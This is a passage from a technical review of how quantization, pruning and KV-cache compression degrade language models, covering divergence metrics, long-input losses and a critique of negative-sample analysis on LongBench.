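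These values can't be read as mean KL per token. At four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, while the median for 8-bit rounding in Almeida Felicio's study was 0.0009. A real divergence of 1.2 nats per token should more than triple perplexity, which 8-bit quantization usually barely changes. The gap may arise partly because the estimate squares the difference for a whole text, so small errors in the same direction add up before squaring. The similar results for 8 and 4 bits also suggest a cause other than rounding, such as a difference in how the software ran the originals and the copies. The scale is useful only for values calculated in the same way.

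### Predictions that failed

Almeida Felicio also tested these findings on new data, with predictions written down in advance. The first test used Python programs written by eight of the original 19 models:

| Prediction for each model | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Token flips grow as a power of KL between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Token flips per unit of total variation have a median of 0.76 to 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
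| Total variation per unit of $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ at each token stays between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| The concentration of KL predicts $\kappa$ to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every compression method stays within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The allowed range for total variation was wide, but the medians were between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction was stricter than the study's own claim, and only 38% of the original combinations of model and text would have met it. Even so, one method was 43% away from the curve. Models with half their weights pruned had more token flips than expected from their KL, because pruning spread the divergence more evenly across the programs' tokens. In a comparison made after the results were known, the median deviation was 2.7% for total variation and 7.5% for KL.

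The second test used three new models, including copies running on the low-precision routines that real servers use. The power of KL was within its range in all 12 combinations of model and text. The ratio of token flips to total variation was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 copies that used real routines or came from published releases. But on code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Too many of the Mistral-Nemo copies also fell outside the expected range on code and Wikipedia text.

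A further prediction was that a factor for converting total variation into the token flip rate would carry over from one text to another with a median error of at most 10%. The errors were 9.5%, 9.8% and, for Mistral-Nemo, 15.6%, compared with 34 to 53% when KL was used instead. Total variation is therefore a good way to estimate the token flip rate on a new text, but the estimate can be off by 10 to 15%. This result can't be extended to FP8, because 10 of the 12 FP8 runs produced invalid numbers.

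That accuracy is enough for some uses. In speculative decoding, a smaller or compressed model drafts several tokens and the original accepts or rejects them, which saves time. When the software samples tokens at random, the chance of accepting a draft token is exactly one minus the total variation. When it always picks the most probable token, acceptance depends on the token flip rate. In vLLM tests of this second case, total variation predicted the acceptance rate with mean errors of 1.1 to 2.4%. KL's errors were 2.5 to 5.1% on arithmetic and about 18 to 22% on code.

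### The same average with different damage

KL, total variation and the token flip rate are all averages, so they can hide a damaged response just as accuracy can. A token flip rate of 1% over 100 responses of 100 tokens each could mean that one token changed in every response or that every token changed in a single response, and mean total variation could be the same in both cases.

Real differences are smaller but still considerable. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization*, 98.1% of tokens matched overall, but the share ranged from 96.1% to 99.6% across the 15 responses. Tokens flipped about ten times as often in the response with the lowest agreement as in the one with the highest. Averaging within each response and then reporting the worst few percent of responses would reveal such cases.

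Divergence also depends on the kind of token. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a reasoning model with its 3-bit copy and found high KL on words of hesitation and low KL on mathematical tokens. The ratio of these high-KL tokens to low-KL tokens was 0.57 in the original's reasoning and 1.15 in the copy's. An average over all tokens would not show that the calculations were largely intact or that the copy used more words of hesitation.

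### A larger distance doesn't always mean worse answers

Two compressed models can have the same accuracy and very different total variation. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared five models with their quantized copies on four benchmarks. They measured total variation once per question, at the first token after the prompt. These are results for two 4-bit formats on MMLU; Q4_0 uses the same precision throughout, while Q4_K keeps the more sensitive parts at higher precision:

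| Model and format | Accuracy change (points) | Flip rate | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K | +0.1 | 2.48% | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_0 | 0.0 | 2.94% | 0.221 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_K | −0.7 | 3.46% | 0.015 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_0 | −1.6 | 6.08% | 0.030 |

Total variation clearly separates the two Llama copies, though their accuracy is almost equal. But in Q4_0, the Mistral copy had about a seventh of the Llama copy's total variation, yet it lost more accuracy and had twice as many flips. This doesn't contradict Almeida Felicio's ratio, because the flips here are changes between right and wrong, and the scoring compared whole answer options. Probability can move between first tokens without affecting that comparison. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can reduce total variation but not increase it. Both original models also scored only 32 to 34%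 on this four-option test, so many of their choices were probably close to guesses.

Total variation is more useful where flips can't occur. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two small models answered "true" to all 3,270 questions before and after compression. Their accuracy stayed at 62.2%, so neither accuracy nor the number of flips could detect any change in the models' probabilities.

KL is useful for identifying badly damaged models but much less useful for choosing among good ones. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantized releases of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on code, mathematics and other tasks. Across all releases, higher KL went with lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Among the releases closest to the originals, the correlations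 were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

That drop in correlation is partly a result of the method, because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "close" so that the correlation below it was not significant. They also repeated the analysis on releases that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and again found almost no correlation (−0.07 and −0.23). Restricting the scores to a narrow range weakens any correlation, and with about 20 releases in each group, a moderate one could go undetected. The results show that KL is a poor guide to small differences in quality, but they don't rule out a relationship.

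They explain the result by separating the number of flips from their direction. Among the close releases, KL correlated with the total number of flips at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. It had little relation to the share of flips that were improvements, and that share determines which copy scores higher when gains and losses nearly cancel.

KL was no better at predicting whether individual answers were correct. Its average was only 8 to 22% higher on programming problems that a quantized model failed than on those it solved. Nikolić and colleagues also compared one release with each of five others on problems that only one of the pair solved. The release with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

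Models with similar token flip rates can differ greatly in accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, both with a mean KL of 0.10 nats and nearly equal token flip rates. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also factors in how strongly the inputs activate each weight, raised it by 4.8 points. Almeida Felicio didn't trace the cause. One copy may have changed more of the numbers and the other more of the wording, or the two may have recovered differently after a changed token, a difference that teacher forcing can't show. Chance may explain some of Wanda's gain, but not the 38-point gap between the copies.

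## Why long inputs lose more than the average shows

Apart from RULER, nearly all the tests so far used questions of a few hundred words or less. Engineers often have more reason to compress a model that reads long inputs, because the KV cache grows with every token. According to *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026), the 16-bit cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 17 GB at 128K tokens, roughly as much as the model's weights. Compression also tends to do the most damage on long inputs, and an average made up mainly of short questions can't show that damage.

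### How distractors magnify a small error

The answer to a question about a long document may rest on a few tokens among tens of thousands. The model finds them through attention, which weights tokens by their match scores. Suppose that one token holds the answer and has a score of 10, and that $N$ other tokens, the distractors, each have a score of 0. The weight of the needed token is then:

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + N}$$

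If rounding changes the needed token's key so that its score drops to 9.5, the weights change as follows:

| Distractors | Weight before | Weight after | Share of the weight lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.930 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.688 | 0.572 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.181 | 0.118 | 35% |

The error is the same in every row. With 1,000 distractors, the needed token still supplies more than 90% of the layer's output. With 10,000, the error raises irrelevant tokens' share from 31% to 43%.

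Random errors in the distractors' keys have the same effect, even if they average zero. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so an error of +1 in the score multiplies a distractor's contribution by 2.72 and an error of −1 multiplies it by 0.37. These average 1.54, not 1. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$, which gives the same weights as in the table. An error that shifts all the scores equally cancels out.

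Errors in the values do less harm than errors in the keys. Value errors enter after the softmax has set the weights, so they can't draw attention to the wrong token, and mixing many values averages some of the errors out. In *D-Quant*, a method for quantizing the cache, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that keys were more sensitive than values. In one test, they gave keys 2.68 bits per number and values 1.84.

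Real distractors vary in score. A long contract may contain hundreds of dates and amounts, and some will match a question almost as well as the right one. If each similar passage has a 0.1% chance of scoring higher than the right one after rounding, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 10 such passages, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

The original model also has trouble with long inputs. In the last row of the table, it gives the needed token only 18% of the weight before any rounding. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents of 32K and 128K tokens, and all but one were less accurate at 128K, with a median drop of 10.4 points. Measuring compression damage therefore requires comparing the compressed model with its original at the same length.

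Errors in a quantized cache can also build up. *KVarN* (2026) explains that each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. If that layer has read a rounded cache, the new keys and values are already slightly wrong before the software rounds them. The model reads these entries when it processes later tokens, so the error can grow as the text gets longer.

Short tests may barely use the rounded part of the cache. Many cache quantizers keep some tokens at full precision. *WUSH-KV* (2026) keeps the first 64 and the latest 256 in its benchmark runs. Those 320 tokens are 80% of a 400-token question but only 0.3% of a 100,000-token document. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) found visible differences in average benchmark accuracy between compression methods, but these nearly vanished when the latest 128 tokens were kept at full precision.

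Quantizing the weights can damage the important tokens too. Methods such as GPTQ normally count every token in their sample text equally. *RSQ* (Sung, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens more if they receive more attention. Compared with a similar method without this step, it raised average accuracy on ten mostly short tasks by 0.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on LongEval, which tests finding values in long texts, by 3.0 points. The larger gain on LongEval fits the idea that long-input answers depend on a few heavily used tokens, although the gain on another long-input benchmark was only 0.6 points.

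### What eviction has to guess

Eviction removes some distractors, which should help the model use the tokens that remain, but it may also delete a token needed to answer a later question, like the address in the contract described earlier. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations. In the first, software compresses a fixed text once and reuses the result for many requests, as with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The software can process the whole text before choosing what to delete, but the questions aren't available yet. In the second, software compresses the cache while the model is writing, before the next tokens exist.

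In both cases the eviction rule has to predict what to keep, and a test makes this easier than it is in practice if the question is available before eviction. Even good predictions may not be enough when an answer draws on several passages. If an answer needs three passages and the rule has an independent 90% chance of keeping each one, it keeps all three only 73% of the time.

Eviction can also remove one instruction and leave another intact. Chen and colleagues tested five eviction methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. They used 541 prompts based on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and compressed only the instructions. As they deleted more of the cache, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others. For example, when prompts contained several instructions, a Llama model almost always followed the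 ones about which language to use if compression was light, but did so far less often as compression increased.

According to Chen and colleagues, eviction affects some instructions more than others because some depend on a few tokens that carry most of their meaning, and because some eviction rules delete more entries from one instruction than from another. Which instructions are affected most also depends on their order, the eviction method and the model. A user whose request contains four instructions may therefore get a fluent answer that follows three and ignores the fourth, which an average over instructions would score as 75%. Evicting a similar share of entries from each instruction reduced the problem.

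The IFEval prompts are short, so these results don't measure the effect of length. They matter for long conversations because a system prompt has to stay in the cache throughout.

### Five quantization methods at up to 128K tokens

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested models with quantized weights on about 9,700 examples. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-3.1 and the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen-2.5. They compared each original with two 8-bit versions (FP8 and GPTQ) and three 4-bit versions (AWQ, GPTQ and NF4, a format from the bitsandbytes library). They quantized activations only in the FP8 versions and did not compress the cache.

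The examples came from five tests. In the 900 examples from RULER, the model has to find one or more values hidden in English text of 8K, 64K or 128K tokens. ONERULER supplied 7,800 similar examples in 26 languages. In half of those examples, the text doesn't contain the answer and the model has to say so. NoCha consists of 723 pairs of claims about whole books, one true and one false, and a model scores only if it judges both correctly. The other two tests have short inputs and longer outputs. In one, the model writes 100 biographies, which are checked for factual accuracy, and in the other it writes 150 stories that have to satisfy up to 39 constraints.

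Averaged over tests and models, the two 8-bit methods lost 0.2 and 0.8 points, though the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which method. AWQ lost 1.8 points, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. For RULER and ONERULER, these averages include only inputs of 64K and 128K tokens.

### Losses by input length

The paper's statistical model for RULER shows how the losses grow with length. These are the accuracies, in percent, that its published coefficients imply for a model and task of average difficulty:

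| Version | 8K tokens | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 77.9 | 60.2 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 99.2 | 77.7 | 58.6 |
| FP8 | 98.4 | 76.9 | 54.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.2 | 76.9 | 52.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 98.3 | 71.5 | 45.9 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 99.2 | 63.6 | 32.4 |

At 8K tokens, every compressed version scores within 1.3 points of the original. At 128K, AWQ loses 8 points, 4-bit GPTQ loses 14 and NF4 loses 28. Averaging the three lengths would give AWQ a loss of 3 points, which is too high for short inputs and less than half the loss for the longest ones. These calculated losses are somewhat larger than those in the plain averages, where the worst 4-bit method lost 23 points at 128K. On ONERULER, a similar calculation gives NF4 a loss of 5 points at 8K tokens and 16 at 128K.

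Mekala and colleagues suggest that the losses grow because of rounding errors in the calculation that encodes each token's position, but they didn't test this.

FP8 lost 5.5 points at 128K, a drop that was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that FP8 is safe, because the analysis overstated the uncertainty by not pairing each compressed model's answers with the original model's answers. The FP8 models also ran on newer processors than the original models did, which may have changed some answers.

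A compressed model's measured loss depends on which results are averaged. Kurtić and colleagues found that a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B kept about 98% of the original's RULER score when averaged over tasks and lengths. Mekala and colleagues found that the same version lost 21.2 points on three RULER retrieval tasks at 64K and 128K tokens. Some of this difference comes from the choice of tasks and some from leaving out the shorter inputs.

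### Losses by task and model

The 4-bit versions lost little on the tests with short inputs. Scores for factual accuracy in biographies fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points on average. In the stories, the share of constraints that models satisfied rose slightly with AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ but fell by 1.0 point with NF4. FP8 had the largest loss on the stories, 1.8 points, although it held up well in most other tests.

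A small drop in score could hide a large change in behaviour. The original Llama-3.1-70B wrote biographies with no checkable claims 29% of the time, compared with 52% for its NF4 version.

No method caused a significant loss on NoCha, but the original models did little better than guessing. They judged about 30% of pairs correctly, and guessing would give 25%. However, the 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.1 points on NoCha without a similar loss on RULER or ONERULER. On 723 pairs, that is more than four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance even among 25 combinations of model and method.

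The difference between models was greatest with NF4. Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on ONERULER at 64K and 128K tokens, while Qwen-2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6. Across all tests, the paper reports a 32% loss for the Llama model and minimal loss for the Qwen model.

The 32% can't be an equally weighted average of the five tests. ONERULER would contribute about 12 points to such an average and RULER at most 2, and losses on the other three tests were generally too small to make up the rest. The figure is probably weighted toward ONERULER, which has 80% of the examples.

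The corresponding figure for Llama-3.1-8B with NF4 is a gain of 0.6%, but this version lost 30.7 points on RULER at 64K and 128K tokens. NF4 had badly damaged the model's ability to find facts in long English texts, yet someone who saw only the average would conclude that it had slightly improved the model. Mekala and colleagues point out that NF4 is the default 4-bit format in widely used software, so many people may be running such models without having chosen the format.

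Qwen-2.5-72B was not robust to every method; its 4-bit GPTQ version lost 10.3 points on RULER. Larger models in a family usually lost less than smaller ones, but Llama-3.1-70B's result on ONERULER is a large exception. It is therefore risky to use results from one combination of model and method to predict how another will handle long inputs.

### Losses by language

On ONERULER's longer inputs, the 8-bit versions' scores changed by less than 2 points in every group of languages. The 4-bit versions lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. NF4, a 4-bit format, lost 14 points in other languages with plenty of training text, and 8.4 points in four languages with much less: Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil. Mekala and colleagues conclude that quantization does more harm in languages other than English.

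Most of that difference comes from one model. Across all languages, NF4 lost an average of about 13 points over the five models, and Llama-3.1-70B's loss of 59 points accounts for 12 of them. The pattern is less clear for the other 4-bit methods. Over all input lengths, AWQ reduced the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) by 16% both in English and in the four languages with less text. 4-bit GPTQ reduced them by 15% in English and 14% in those four languages.

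The same reduction in the odds of a correct answer can lower accuracy by different numbers of percentage points. The original models were right about 91% of the time in English and 65% of the time in the four other languages, so the same reduction removes more correct answers in those languages. This loss still affects the people who use them, but it may be larger because the original models were weaker in those languages, not because of any special sensitivity to rounding. Li and colleagues found similar trends in English and Chinese in 2024, though they tested short texts.

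### Earlier results and exceptions

Li and colleagues also tested how quantization affects performance on longer texts. In their main test, LongEval, the model reads a long list of lines that each pair an invented name with a number, and it has to return the number for one name. They used 500 examples at each of six lengths, from about 4K to 16K tokens. The lines look much alike, so there are many the model could confuse with the right one.

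Quantizing only the weights or only the cache caused larger losses on texts of at least 4K tokens than on shorter ones. At the same number of bits, most models lost more from a quantized cache than from quantized weights. To keep losses below 2%, Li and colleagues recommended a 4-bit cache for texts under 4K tokens and an 8-bit cache for longer ones. They warned that this advice might not apply to other models.

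The differences between model families were large. The LongChat models lost noticeable accuracy beyond 6K tokens even with an 8-bit cache. The Vicuna models lost almost no accuracy with an 8-bit cache but did lose accuracy with a 4-bit one, while the Mistral models could use a 4-bit cache without significant loss. The original Mistral models had scored close to 100%, which suggests they had more margin for error.

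Quantizing weights and activations together generally did not cause larger losses on longer texts, an exception to the link between length and damage. However, the LongChat family lost accuracy beyond 9K tokens even when both were quantized to 8 bits.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found similarly mixed results. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They asked small models to write a title for a scientific abstract in the style of its author, using the author's earlier abstracts and titles as examples. The table gives the change in word overlap with the real titles after 4-bit quantization with AWQ:

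| Earlier papers in the prompt | Llama 2 | OpenChat | Zephyr | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6% | −0.5% | −0.4% | +1.2% |
| 5 | −10.3% | −0.7% | −2.1% | −0.7% |
| As many as fit in 4K tokens | −16.8% | −1.1% | −7.7% | −1.1% |
| As many as fit in 8K tokens | not tested | −1.0% | −18.7% | −0.8% |

The 4-bit version of OpenChat kept nearly all of the original's score at every length, while Llama 2 and Zephyr lost more as the prompt grew. OpenChat and Zephyr are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model, so sharing a base model didn't make them equally robust. Yazan and colleagues conclude that quantization does little harm when a small model performs the task well. The task matters too. When predicting a user's product ratings, Mistral's 4-bit version got steadily worse with more documents.

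Other tests showed no extra damage from longer inputs, but they used inputs far shorter than 128K tokens. *GlowQ* (2026) tested 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with a correction for rounding errors, on 15 tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-text tests. With inputs cut to 4K or 8K tokens, most scores stayed within a few points of the original model's. This doesn't conflict with the results of Mekala and colleagues, who also found little loss at 8K tokens. LongBench averages can also hide large losses on single examples, as the next section explains.

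*E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* reports that all five models it tested with a 2-bit cache found a single fact in 4K, 8K and 16K tokens of unrelated text every time. Two competing compression methods also succeeded every time, so this test can't rank the three methods. The test is easy because nothing in the surrounding text resembles the fact. The hardest RULER tasks contain many similar entries or ask for a 32-character code, where one wrong character makes the answer wrong.

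### Long answers from newer models

Text a model writes also goes into the cache, so a long chain of reasoning can cause the same difficulty as a long document. *WUSH-KV* tested 2-bit caches on Qwen3, a newer family of reasoning models, and compared its own method with another called OSCAR. On a set of mathematics problems and a set of science questions, the original Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,000 to 17,000 tokens per problem, and OSCAR lowered its scores by 5.8 and 4.5 points. On competition mathematics and coding, the original wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, and OSCAR lowered its scores by 33 and 27 points.

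The harder problems also needed the longest answers, so the comparison doesn't separate length from difficulty. Many of the failures came from answers that never finished. On the coding test, the model with OSCAR's cache reached its limit of 92,160 tokens without a valid answer 71% of the time, compared with 11% for the original.

The better method also depended on the test. With the larger Qwen3-32B, OSCAR scored slightly higher than WUSH-KV on the mathematics problems (93.1% compared with 91.9%) and the science questions (60.6% compared with 59.3%). On coding, the original scored 61.9%, WUSH-KV 43.1% and OSCAR 27.8%. A developer who chose between them using only the mathematics and science scores would have picked OSCAR, which did much worse on coding. In separate tests of finding information in long inputs, WUSH-KV also kept more of its accuracy than OSCAR on the longest ones.

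## Negative-sample analysis of compressed caches

The long-input losses described so far are averages over a task, a length or a language. Gao and colleagues instead looked at individual requests. They collected examples that the original model handled well but versions with a compressed KV cache handled badly, and called them negative samples.

### LongBench and the four compressors

The examples came from *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a collection of long-text tests with 4,750 examples from 21 datasets. The English texts average 6,711 words and the Chinese texts average 13,386 characters.

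| Task type | Examples | Typical task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 750 | Answer a question about a research paper | F1 |
| Questions on several documents | 800 | Combine facts from Wikipedia articles | Mostly F1 |
| Summarization | 800 | Summarize a government report | ROUGE-L |
| Few-shot learning | 800 | Follow solved examples in the prompt | Varies |
| Synthetic tasks | 600 | Find the passage that a summary describes | Exact match |
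| Code completion | 1,000 | Write the next line of a program | Edit similarity |

F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Edit similarity is high when few character changes would turn the model's line of code into the real one. Bai and colleagues warn that F1 and ROUGE-L may not reflect the quality of a response and can underrate models that write longer ones.

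Models can also answer some questions without the document. On HotpotQA, one of the sets built from Wikipedia, a small Llama 2 model scored 25.4 with the articles and 25.5 without them. If a model answers from what it learned in training, damage to its cache may not lower its score.

The texts are short by current standards. The newer benchmark *LongBench Pro* (2026) has 1,500 samples of 8K to 256K tokens. Compression tends to do more harm on longer inputs, so *LongBench Pro* would probably have more negative samples under the same analysis.

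Gao and colleagues tested two methods that quantize the cache and two that evict tokens from it. KIVI rounds the values token by token and the keys channel by channel, where a channel is one position in the key vectors of many tokens. It keeps the latest 128 tokens at full precision. GEAR also rounds, then stores a compact estimate of the rounding errors and exact copies of the most extreme 2% of the numbers. With either method, the model reads the prompt using exact keys and values, and rounding affects the model only while it writes the answer.

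StreamingLLM keeps the first 64 tokens and the latest 448, and deletes everything in between. H2O also keeps the latest 448, but fills the other 64 places with the tokens that have received the most attention. Both keep 512 tokens, roughly 6% of an average English text in LongBench.

### How the method finds negative samples

Gao and colleagues took their criterion from Li and colleagues, who had recommended bit widths that kept the loss on a benchmark within 2%. They applied the idea to single examples, in four steps:

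1. Run the original model on every example and score each answer.
2. Keep the examples on which it scored at or above its average.
3. Run a chosen set of compressors on the same examples.
4. Mark an example as negative if every compressor in the set scores below $(1 - \theta)$ times the original's score, where $\theta$ is the threshold.

In symbols, with $s_i$ for the original's score on example $i$, $\bar{s}$ for its average and $s_i^{a}$ for the score with compressor $a$ from the set $A$:

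$$i \text{ is negative if } \quad s_i \ge \bar{s} \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{a \in A} s_i^{a} < (1-\theta)\, s_i$$

The second step appears only in a footnote, which doesn't specify the average. It can't be the average over all of LongBench, which was 41.2 for the Llama model, because that model scored only 31.6 on the summarization examples that passed the filter. Each task or dataset presumably has its own average.

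Here are five invented examples from one task, with three compressors and a threshold of 10%:

| Example | Original | 90% of original | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | below average | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | below average | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.60 | | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

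The second step drops examples 4 and 5, so the analysis leaves out X's gains on both and Y's complete failure on example 4. Of the remaining three, X fails on examples 1 and 2, Y on 1 and 3, and Z on 2 and 3. Each compressor alone has two negative samples. X and Y together have one, example 1, and all three together have none, because no example makes all three fail. Adding a compressor to the set can never increase the number of negative samples.

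X has the same mean as the original, 0.60, but on its two negatives the original averages 0.85 and X averages 0.35.

### Results for Llama and Mistral

Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 10% to build a benchmark of negative samples, then scored each method on it. These are the results, with the averages over all of LongBench for comparison:

| | Original | KIVI | GEAR | H2O | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
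| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| All of LongBench | 41.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| Negatives: question answering | 52.0 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| Negatives: summarization | 31.6 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Negatives: code | 97.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | |
| All of LongBench | 33.3 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Negatives: question answering | 26.8 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
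| Negatives: summarization | 27.2 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Negatives: code | 90.8 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 64.7 | 59.6 |

With KIVI, both models averaged 0.1 points higher than their originals. But the Llama model's score fell from 52.0 to 28.8 on the question-answering negatives and from 97.0 to 30.0 on the code negatives, where 97.0 means the output almost exactly matched the correct line. If 1% of the question-answering examples lose 23 points, the question-answering average falls by only 0.23.

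The study plots the number of negatives against the threshold but doesn't state how many the final benchmark contains. On each model, KIVI and GEAR have the same code score to one decimal place, which suggests that the code results are based on few examples.

Gao and colleagues found many negatives at a threshold of 10%, even for KIVI and GEAR. The number has to fall as the threshold rises, because any example that loses more than 30% of its score also loses more than 10%. Pairing KIVI with GEAR, or H2O with StreamingLLM, reduced the negatives but didn't eliminate them. Gao and colleagues suggest that combining compressors is a feasible way to avoid failures, but they counted negatives as if the best compressor were chosen every time. In practice, the software would have to tell in advance which compressor suits each request.

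Summarization and question answering were the most fragile tasks for both kinds of compression and both models. Gao and colleagues explain that a summary depends on the whole text, so any lost information can harm it, and that details lost early in a question-answering task may matter later. They propose using a small model to predict each request's task type, then choosing the compression to suit it.

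### Why the scores on negatives had to fall

The method chooses examples as negatives because their scores fell, so a drop on them is guaranteed. With a threshold of 10%, any compressor used in the selection must score below 46.8 on question-answering negatives where the original scored 52.0. The actual drops were much larger than this minimum for question answering and code. But they describe only examples chosen because their scores fell, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much KIVI would harm a typical request.

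A significance test on the negatives wouldn't help either. Ten negatives scored as right or wrong are, by definition, ten losses and no gains, so McNemar's test would give a $p$ of 1/1,024 even if the compressor had done no lasting harm.

The problem is easier to see if the two models in the invented example swap roles. The analysis then starts from compressor X and keeps examples 3, 4 and 5, where X scored at or above its average. The original model scores more than 10% below X on examples 4 and 5. On those two, X averages 0.85 and the original 0.35, exactly the reverse of the first result. The same rule would therefore make the original look like a badly damaged version of X. KIVI's average on LongBench matched the original model's, so swapping roles would probably produce large drops there too.

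Ordinary run-to-run variation can also produce negatives. Gao and colleagues report no rerun of the original model, although they did include a comparison of this kind in their study of response lengths, where they varied the randomness of the original's token choices. The rerun by Kübler and colleagues, which flipped 1.3% of answers without any compression, shows what the method would make of an undamaged model. Their scores are right or wrong, so the second step keeps every question that the original got right. The table applies the method to that rerun and to their FP8 cache:

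| | Rerun, no compression | FP8 cache |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the first run | 10,728 | 10,728 |
| Negatives (right at first, then wrong) | 163 (1.5%) | 1,241 (11.6%) |
| Change in average (points) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Original's score on the negatives | 100 | 100 |
| New score on the negatives | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same in both columns, even though only the FP8 cache reduced accuracy. A total loss on the negatives is therefore not evidence of damage when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. The number of negatives is much more informative, since the FP8 cache produced nearly eight times as many as the rerun.

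The difference was smaller on the MATH problems, where the rerun turned 162 of 2,261 right answers wrong and the FP8 cache turned 448 wrong. The FP8 version ran those problems on one processor instead of eight, a change that lost 178 right answers even without compression.

It is hard to say how many of the LongBench negatives come from this kind of variation. Almost all the answers lost in the rerun were long written solutions. LongBench's answers to questions are usually short and its code answers are a single line, so a rerun would probably change few of them. Its summaries are longer, so small numerical errors have more chances to change the text.

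Requiring every compressor to fail gives only some protection against chance, because compressors tend to flip the same close decisions. If their failures were independent, two compressors that each failed on 5% of examples would both fail on only 0.25%. Li and colleagues measured how close the decisions were on Winogrande, the pronoun test, with OPT-30B. They calculated the perplexity of the sentence under each reading and took the standard deviation between the two. It averaged 0.054 on questions the model got right before and after quantization, 0.041 on those it got wrong both times, and about 0.01 on those that changed. An example that fails under both KIVI and GEAR may therefore just be a close decision that a rerun could also change.

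### Relative thresholds and graded scores

With graded scores, a fixed percentage threshold allows much smaller absolute losses on low-scoring tasks than on high-scoring ones. At the 10% threshold, a code answer that scored 0.97 has to lose about 0.10 to become a negative, while a summary that scored 0.30 has to lose only 0.03. For example, if a summary and its reference are both 100 words long and share 30 words in the same order, the ROUGE-L score is 0.30. If the compressed model's summary is just as long but shares only 26, the score is 0.26 and the example counts as a negative, though few readers would notice the four-word difference.

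The second step makes such cases more common, because it favours examples on which the original model was lucky. If every summary averaged 0.25 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, the summaries that scored at or above average in the first run would have a mean of about 0.274, purely by luck. If the same undamaged model ran again, about 45% of them would fall more than 10% below their first score. Real summaries also differ in difficulty, which weakens the effect, and no one has published how much LongBench summaries vary between runs of the same model. Still, this possibility makes it less certain that summarization is as fragile as it appears. The summarization negatives also had the smallest losses for the Llama model, 22 to 25% of the original's score, compared with 45% for question answering and 69% for code under KIVI.

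Word overlap can also give a right answer a lower score because it is longer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1, but "It is Paris" has an F1 of 0.5 because only one of its three words matches, so it would count as a negative. This matters because Gao and colleagues found that compressed caches tend to make responses longer.

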